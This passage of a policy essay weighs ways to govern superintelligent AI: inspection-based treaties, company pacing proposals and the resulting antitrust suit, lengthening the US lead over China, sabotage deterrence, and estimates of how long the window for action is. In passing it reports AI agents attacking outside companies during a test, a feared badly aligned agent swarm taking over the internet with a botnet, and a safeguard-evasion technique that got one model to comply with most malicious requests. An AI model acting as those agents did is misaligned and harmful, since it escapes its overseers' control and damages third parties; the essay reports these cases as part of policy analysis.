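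An early treaty would thus depend on people rather than devices. Somebody would have to recruit inspectors, adapt large data centres and find secure buildings for smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to pay for pilot inspections and locate chips before they sign a treaty. Otherwise nobody would be ready to do the work that the timetable sets for the first day.

### Political will

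Inspections will not begin unless governments want them. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI. MIRI replies that many policies lacked support until they suddenly gained it. A near miss, public pressure, or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers could change minds. This reply is fair, but it gives no reason to think that change will come soon enough.

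By late 2026, there was some political movement toward binding limits on AI. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported bills in the United States and Britain that would ban the technology. Miotti counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have warned of extinction and called for binding limits. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both signed an autumn 2025 call for prohibition. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, treat technology executives' warnings as grounds for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was once the State Department's top lawyer.

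None of this commits any government. Miotti himself sees very little interest in Washington in international cooperation and thinks most policymakers do not yet take the danger seriously. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home first and then seek an agreement in which members use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against anyone outside it. The United States could pass a ban without waiting for a treaty, but China would remain free to pursue superintelligence in the meantime.

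Miotti also expects the opportunity to pass, because within a few years better algorithms and smaller chips might make a superintelligence project too small to monitor. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning. According to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), however, rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore.

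Governments might save time by starting talks before they know what the rules should be. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that countries with a shared goal can work out the details in negotiation and revise them later. It contrasts the nuclear treaties, which served the widely shared aim of avoiding nuclear war, with the pandemic agreement, which never had an agreed purpose. The post also expresses doubt that ready-made texts such as MIRI's will determine what governments eventually sign.

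One of its examples is less encouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union answered with a plan with the same aim but a different method. They could not agree, and a treaty against the spread of these weapons took another two decades. Countries that share a goal can begin talks, but disagreement about inspection can still delay a treaty until it is too late.

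### Treaties written before the incentives exist

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks the whole approach comes too early. He argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the main powers have no interest in any governance design, and he disputes the common view that governments face a coordination problem that a clever enough design could solve.

He argues that the United States can regulate its own companies without help from abroad and wants little from other countries on AI. Verification would expose secrets that both it and China guard closely. Smaller countries care less and know less, and the leading countries would suspect that any proposal from them was an attempt to catch up. He cites the American plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips as a sign of how little most governments understood. The plan put India in the second tier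 and split the members of the European Union between tiers. He thinks governments that grasped what was at stake would have fought hard over their places.

Leicht's second argument is that even if every government agreed today, each would change its view of AI several times before a treaty was ready. Negotiators might begin with deepfakes, copyright or jobs and end with misuse and strategic advantage, and each shift would bring in more senior politicians with little reason to keep the earlier bargains. Something similar happened to the European Union's AI Act, which started as technical consumer law and nearly collapsed when AI became politically important. The MIRI team's own material also suggests that treaties can be slow. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that the START nuclear treaty followed nine years of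 intermittent negotiation.

Leicht expects narrow agreements, made in a hurry after something has gone wrong, such as a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks or the spread of a dangerous system to a rogue state. He does not conclude that a company should act alone. His model for these agreements is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and had the support of the United States, Russia and China, though it did not last. He says experts should meanwhile make sure that governments understand AI and keep short, modular proposals ready for leaders to adopt at short notice. He warns that agreements made in such conditions can go badly wrong, as the Treaty of Versailles did.

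Leicht's objection applies most to MIRI's complete agreement, which would require rivals to accept inspections, research bans and a legal basis for bombing in a single text. The agreement's first stages are much closer to what he wants. A hotline or advance notice of training runs would make sense to a government still undecided about superintelligence. He also wrote before the United States and China held their 2026 AI talks, so his description of their interests may be out of date in places.

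Waiting for a crisis may also leave too little time for a treaty. A cyberattack by a fairly weak model could frighten governments before anyone has a catastrophic system, leaving some years to negotiate. But if the first serious alarm is a catastrophic system, a limit on training comes too late. Leicht's approach therefore depends on early accidents that are survivable but alarming enough to change policy.

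### Cheating

A treaty signed in time can still fail. Sceptics point to North Korea, which joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb, and to Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear warheads on its soil in 1994 in return for assurances that Russia later broke. They conclude that such promises bind only countries with little wish to break them.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and did not test a nuclear weapon until 2006. The treaty probably accounts for only part of those 21 years, but a delay even half as long would be valuable if AI rivals would otherwise catch up in months. The security assurances given to Ukraine included no means of enforcement. MIRI's draft treaty at least provides for it, although nobody can know whether one nuclear power would bomb another's data centre. If the accused were the United States or China, enforcement seems more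 likely to stop at sanctions and sabotage.

A harder problem is that the two sides may want different things from a race. Soviet and American leaders both expected to lose a nuclear war, but a government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive victory has a reason to cheat even if it knows that its rival is keeping the agreement. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes. Such a pact would help two governments that would each stop if they could be sure of the other, but would not satisfy one that wants to win. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should change such a government's mind. Their case depends on leaders coming to believe in the danger, which better inspection cannot bring about.

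Some critics fear that an easily evaded treaty would be worse than none, because careful developers would stop while unscrupulous governments continued in secret. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but ran a huge secret weapons programme into the early 1990s. The draft AI agreement would have an inspectorate, which that convention lacks, and the United States and China would also spy independently. A cheat could still try to avoid the search for AI chips by training on ordinary processors spread among many buildings. These processors are much slower, so the project would need far more machines and people, but better algorithms would reduce that handicap every year.

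Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement may not last as long as it needs to. They foresee that leaders who suspect a hidden project will have to choose between living with that risk and leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. A country that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender its large clusters, and the other members may attack it if it resumes the work. A government that believed it was losing a secret race would have little reason to wait out the year.

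## The case for national and company steps first and agreement later

A government that suspects its rivals of cheating may leave a treaty, and one that doubts the danger may never sign. Some people therefore favour steps that a single company or country can take now, which would do some good without a treaty and might make one easier to reach. They disagree about where to start. Some want the leading companies to slow down, others want the United States to lengthen its lead over China, and others expect rival states to hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

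### Slowing the leaders

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces their successors.

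The letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gave the main argument for starting early. If companies and governments have not laid the groundwork when they need to slow down, they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

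Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the danger remains if they keep going.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies during a test. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In his view, a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling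 dangerous ones. Today's models are capable enough for that research, and he thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
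2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify one.

Anthropic committed to the first step, letting evaluators in, without waiting for anyone else, and the evaluators had started work by the end of November. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The steps need not happen strictly in order, but the first makes the others easier to check. Evaluators who already know how a laboratory trains its models could detect a breach of a common limit sooner than inspectors who arrive after an agreement is signed. That would shorten the work of building verification, the last stage of making an agreement, at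 least among companies that let the evaluators in. The Chinese government would still have to decide whether to believe evaluators invited by an American company.

### Agreement among the companies

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed with Amodei by the evening of the day he published, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier, and neither Washington nor Beijing took up the proposal that weekend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called outside evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and promised that OpenAI "will do the same", in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

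Critics asked why the companies should be in charge of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's speed can protect whoever is in front, which is a reason for someone other than the leader to set it, though not a reason to reject it.

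American competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to improve products more slowly looks a lot like one. A company may slow down or admit evaluators on its own without breaking this rule. Amodei's second step is legally riskier, and he wrote that the companies would need a narrow government waiver for some of their safety discussions. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

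On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built almost entirely from the executives' public statements, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs do not say the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the replies as acceptance, and his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their talks might be illegal. They want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

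Whatever the court decides, a company's lawyers now have a reason to keep it out of such talks. A general exemption might let the companies agree on other things too, such as prices. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for such an exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. The plaintiffs stress that no agency had compelled the companies to act, which suggests a way around the problem. If a law required every developer to meet the same limit, the companies would not need to agree on one among themselves.

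But such a law could take years. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* raised this objection to an earlier proposal by Amodei, in which lawmakers would begin with transparency rules and use what they learned to write stricter ones. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but California didn't pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years, so another three-year wait for binding rules would be too long.

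The White House chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, technology executives met President Trump at the White House and accepted an accord on what it called super intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the commitments include internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and that the administration was considering whether to make them legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may spread something like Amodei's first step to other companies, but a promise to press ahead is nearly the opposite of his second step.

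### How much time pacing buys

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. In the meantime, Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

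The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumed that six more generations of models would lead to one that Anthropic could no longer stop, and that all progress would cease during each wait. Six waits would add up to 84 days. On the same assumptions, the waits in the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

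Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to as well. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome unconditionally. Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says, though, that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the strategy behind this answer. Anthropic hopes to lead the field and persuade other companies to adopt safer practices, but its success also makes them race faster.

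Pacing mostly delays the start of the window, because the first developer reaches the dangerous capability later. Governments can use those months to negotiate. But if only the leader slows down, the follower gap shrinks, and the window is shorter once it opens. Anthropic's voluntary measures shorten its lead over Chinese developers by a few weeks out of several months, so they give governments little extra time. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every American company would give governments more time but would also shorten the lead more. Amodei therefore wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking an agreement with it.

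### Preparing for a decision to slow down

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found the July letter vague. It said the signatories had not justified their claims that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to pace was a good response. IFP found some evidence for the first claim. It thought the other two relied more on argument than measurement but were serious enough to justify preparation.

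IFP proposed a conditional form of pacing. The government would specify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing medical applications or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. People who disagree about how fast automated research will advance could accept the same rule, because it would take effect only if a company crossed a threshold.

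Most of IFP's 23 recommendations would be useful before any agreement, and several would speed one up. IFP wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. The Center would help lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology, including a data centre whose work outsiders could fully check. Intelligence agencies would learn to monitor other countries' computing without those countries' consent.

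IFP's advice on China combines cooperation with pressure. The US government would use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability, and would prepare ways to verify that each side follows them. Countries with national AI institutes would work together on the same problems. The United States would also tighten its restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment and protect its companies' models from theft and copying. IFP expects the resulting lead to give the government more time and leverage. But these restrictions and protections might make Chinese officials less willing to open their data centres for verification.

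Much of the preparation would still be useful if no agreement with China followed. The government would know more about automated research, and better defences against cyberattacks and disease would help no matter who built the dangerous system. But once a company crossed a severe threshold, the United States would have to choose between slowing down while China continued and letting its own companies continue too. Preparation cannot remove that choice, but it could make it less bad if the United States had a long enough lead to slow down for a while and still be ahead.

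### Lengthening the lead first

Anthropic had argued for such a lead in May, four months before Amodei called for pacing. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) estimated that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It said that Chinese laboratories stayed close by smuggling American chips or renting them abroad, and by training on the outputs of American models. If the United States and its allies closed both routes, the paper said, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

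Gan's model of catching up gives a rough idea of whether this is plausible. Suppose the follower starts a steady six months behind, as in Gan's main scenario, chip controls halve the speed of its own research, and a ban on copying halves the rate at which it absorbs the leader's knowledge. The gap would then widen towards a limit of about 13½ months, taking around two years to reach 12. On these assumptions, if the policy began in May 2026, the lead would just reach the bottom of Anthropic's range by May 2028 and would never reach 24 months. Stronger measures could do better, but even successful ones need time that a government alarmed by a recent breakthrough may not have.

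Anthropic expects a longer US lead over China to help with safety at home. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to impose rules that might put them behind. Anthropic also thinks a lead would improve the prospects for talks, because the United States would have more influence over Chinese safety practices and could offer cooperation on AI and trade from a stronger position.

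Anthropic has some reason to worry about Chinese safety practices. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories published any safety evaluation results. When government testers used a common technique for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions on Chinese developers, because they would weaken its competitors.

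Critics object that a coalition of democracies leaves out states whose consent any lasting settlement would need. *2028* is mostly about staying ahead of China, the only other country with well-funded laboratories at the frontier, and says little about what China would want in return for restraint. Amodei's June essay on AI policy drew similar criticism. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described his idea of cooperation as mainly an alliance of like-minded democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* accepted his account of the danger, but argued that risks on that scale extend beyond the coalition. It proposed a United Nations process on verification, in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attack would help set the standards,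 and a body outside the coalition with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

The proposal would give more countries a say, but a process open to every member of the United Nations is probably one of the slowest ways to reach agreement. Anthropic can also reply that it does not want to exclude China for good. It supports talks with Chinese experts, and Amodei's third step calls for talks between governments. The dispute is about the order of the steps, which matters because the lead changes what each side wants. A government that is far ahead and still pulling away has less to gain from a limit that binds it too, while one that is far behind may suspect that the limit would keep it there permanently. Early American proposals to control nuclear weapons met this difficulty when only the United States had the bomb.

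Modest agreements, at least, do not seem to require a long lead. In September 2026, when American models were still only months ahead, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Limits on training would require much more of both governments. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

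If an agreement never comes, the strategy only delays Chinese developers by a year or two before they reach the dangerous capability. That delay would be worth having if Americans used it to build defences or learn how to control such systems, but worth much less if American companies spent it racing one another, since a lead over China does not make them more careful. Any time the United States uses for a pause also shortens the lead that was supposed to persuade China to negotiate.

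### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists look for restraint that would not depend on cooperation or a large lead. The best-known proposal appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They argue that a state which tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, because it might succeed and dominate them or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have good reason to disable the project before it finished. If each leading state expects its project to be disabled, none has much to gain from trying.

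Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to punish an attack afterward, so they have to notice the project in time. The three authors believe the leading powers are already in this position, because AI projects are easier to sabotage than to build.

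Under the proposal, a state would begin by spying on its rivals' laboratories. If it found a dangerous project, it could have insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the training. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. To limit such a conflict, states would make clear in advance what they would attack and how they would escalate. They would also build large data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of each project to avoid attacking a harmless one by mistake. Besides deterring rival states, the United States would keep advanced chips and stolen models away from terrorists, whom the threat of sabotage would be unlikely to deter, and strengthen its own economy and armed forces.

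Deterrence could keep the window from opening, since nobody would complete the first dangerous system while deterrence held. It might also make an agreement more attractive. A state that expects its rivals to wreck a secret project loses less by giving the project up, and inspections would protect its legitimate data centres from attack. Deterrence can begin before any legislature ratifies a treaty or the other side signs one, though rivals need time to prepare agents, access to the right networks and a credible threat.

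How reliable the sabotage must be depends on what is at stake. Suppose that superintelligence is worth *V* to the state that builds it, that a failed attempt costs it *L*, and that its rivals stop the attempt with probability *s*. The attempt is a bad bet only if

*s* > *V* / (*V* + *L*)

If the prize is worth ten times the loss, the rivals must succeed about 91 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of discovering the project and a 95 per cent chance of then disabling it give a combined chance of just over 90 per cent, which is slightly too low. Deterrence is easier against a government that fears losing control of the system, because that government values the prize less, and hardest against one that thinks superintelligence is both safe and decisive.

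For this reason, much of the criticism concerns how well rivals can observe each other's progress. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could easily misjudge it. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether the researchers inside have discovered a better algorithm. A state might miss a breakthrough, or attack a rival over one that never happened. Defenders of MAIM reply that the largest projects involve many employees and enormous sites, and that the companies' security is weak enough for a determined intelligence service to follow their work. This reply is more convincing for today's companies than for a secret government project. It would also be less convincing if companies followed the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* to protect their models better from theft.

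Critics also doubt that states could agree on when to attack. AI improves gradually, so a bid for dominance has no obvious starting point comparable to a missile launch. Supporters suggest a threshold such as fully automated AI research, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human involvement. Amodei wants to slow this activity down, and several companies are already moving towards it. A state that waited for full automation might strike too late, but one that attacked at the first sign of it would be bombing ordinary commercial research.

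Deterrence also risks escalation, because an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Leaders who know this may not carry out the threat, and rivals who realise that may go ahead. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer critics by comparing deterrence with the alternatives. They argue that covert sabotage is less provocative than an air raid, and that an unrestrained race to superintelligence might itself lead to war. This is a reasonable defence against people who would let the race run, but a weaker one against people who would rather negotiate limits before either side has a system worth attacking.

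If the negotiations never succeed, the powers would have to keep watching and threatening each other indefinitely. Sabotage usually leaves the knowledge behind, so the target can rebuild, perhaps in several protected places. As training becomes cheaper, more states could start dangerous projects, and the new projects would be smaller and harder to find. Two governments might keep this up for some years if they only had to watch a few giant data centres, but ten governments watching thousands of smaller sites would have many more chances to miss a project or attack the wrong one.

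## How long the window is

How much time governments have depends on when some developer first reaches a dangerous capability, and on how long others then take to catch up. Governments that wait for the first dangerous system before starting work will have only the second period. Evidence about one period is little help in estimating the other, since AI could advance very quickly with every other developer two years behind the leader, or slowly with several companies tied for the lead.

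### When a dangerous capability might arrive

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and times them. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

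The trend looks reliable for the kind of work METR tests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis of METR's earlier tasks with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The estimates of the horizons were less certain, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

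The link between the horizon and danger is much less clear. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most real work depends on other people and on knowledge of the project. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore cannot necessarily replace an experienced employee for a day. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Nobody has established what horizon, if any, would make a model catastrophic.

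Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from METR's trend with records of internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons for everyday work doubled as quickly as METR's, they would be about a year and a half behind. Naam thinks they are growing more slowly, which would make the delay longer. However, some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, and Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be ahead of both companies.

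AI's contribution to its own development could make all these trends out of date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes an 11-week study in which METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Its estimate of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of it.

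The assessment still changed some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone would be speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all the forecasters now expect that in 2027 AI will become good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI. By their simpler calculations, this would happen between July 2027 and mid-2028. But the largest single influence on the new forecast was METR's report, which covers one company and mostly tasks with clear answers.

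Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

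Amodei's warning gives the earliest date. In September 2026, he feared that within six to 12 months, or by March to September 2027, a swarm of agents could hold the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He assumed the swarm would be more capable than the OpenAI agents behind the earlier attack, but about as badly aligned. Amodei sees unreleased models, but he did not present a calculation to support this judgement.

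An accident of this kind could happen at the leading company, with no follower involved. Governments would then have to act before that company developed the capability, and they would gain no time even if followers took very long to catch up.

### How far behind the followers are

The leading American AI company's closest rivals are other American companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of model capability. In October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points, just behind the joint leaders, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November Anthropic had a new model at 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). These companies pass each other every few weeks or months. Anyone who fears a careless second developer of any nationality should therefore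 assume a very short gap, although all three companies are at least subject to American law.

Developers of open-weight models are a little further back. Since January 2026 their models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch's index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a gap of 4.4 months using METR's task data.

For each major release, Raschka measured how much earlier a public closed model had reached the same score, and found a wider range. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon's Ergo 175. The lag also depends on the date it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed.

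Kimi is Chinese, so about three months is also a rough estimate of how far China is behind the leading American models. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. A ban on American open-weight releases would therefore have done little to keep this level of ability from spreading.

Epoch's data for an earlier Chinese model suggest a longer gap. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November, so the Chinese model was between five and eight months behind. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 was 148 to 159 points, which includes Epoch's central estimate for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released three days later. It is hard to tell from scores this uncertain whether a gap is three months or eight.

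The gap also depends on the skill. On hacking and related skills, the best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Barry put it six to seven months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, which drew on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions or similar material, which might explain why the gap is smaller on public tests.

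Scher and colleagues used 2025 benchmark data for the estimate mentioned earlier, that other developers would take around six months to catch up with today's best models if America paused, and a couple of years if China paused too. They add that nobody knows how long it would then take to reach superintelligence, so catching up would not necessarily bring immediate catastrophe.

If the benchmark gap was six months in 2025, six months is probably too low an estimate of the window, because a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader in Gan's main scenario. However, the gap is below six months in newer measurements, which lowers the estimate.

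### Why a benchmark gap may mislead

All these figures apply to a world in which the leading companies sell access to most of their best models. A follower can train on those models' answers, study how a product behaves and learn from customers which methods work. If the leader kept a dangerous model entirely private, the follower would lose most of that help and might need much longer than four months to match that model. Copying can also make a follower look closer than it is, because a model trained on the leader's answers may do well on familiar questions even if the follower lacks the research skill that produced the original.

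Security could matter more than research skill, because a theft would close the window at once. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained an automated researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's parameters.

Unreleased models add another error, since these comparisons count from public release. If Anthropic reaches a capability three months before selling it, its lead over a follower that releases immediately is three months longer than it appears. The lead could also be shorter than it appears, because a Chinese company may hold back its best work for longer. The danger could also begin before public release, since a company's agents can do damage while it is using them only internally.

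Faster AI research can widen or narrow the gap between the leader and its nearest follower. Suppose that at the old pace the leader would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months and the follower in 18. If AI doubles only the leader's pace, the leader arrives in six months and the follower still takes 18, so the gap grows from six months to 12. If AI doubles the pace of both, they arrive in six and nine months, and the gap shrinks to three months.

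Governments would have 18 months before the follower arrives in the first case, the same as at the old pace, but only nine in the second. Which case is more likely depends on whether followers can get equally good AI researchers and enough chips to run them. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10 per cent. That favours the leader, but a company that sells its best AI research assistant worldwide also speeds up its competitors.

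Comparisons with the leader can also hide how capable the followers already are. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that trailed the leaders on hacking by six to seven months, still built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for around $1,000 each in a controlled test by Epoch. It did so by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

### Whether institutions set the pace

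Some researchers doubt that the window should be measured by how fast a capability spreads. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

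If they are right, the harm from a capability may come well after the follower gap has closed. A hospital, a bank or an army needs time to reorganise around a new tool, and governments can learn from early failures in the meantime. Preparing for followers to have the capability would then matter more than trying to deny it to every one of them.

The Firefox test shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. The attacks worked because users had not yet received existing fixes, so faster updates would have stopped them without anyone losing access to the model. But a criminal can start using a better hacking tool without waiting for a committee's approval or a new payroll system, so attackers may adopt a capability faster than the organisations that have to defend against it.

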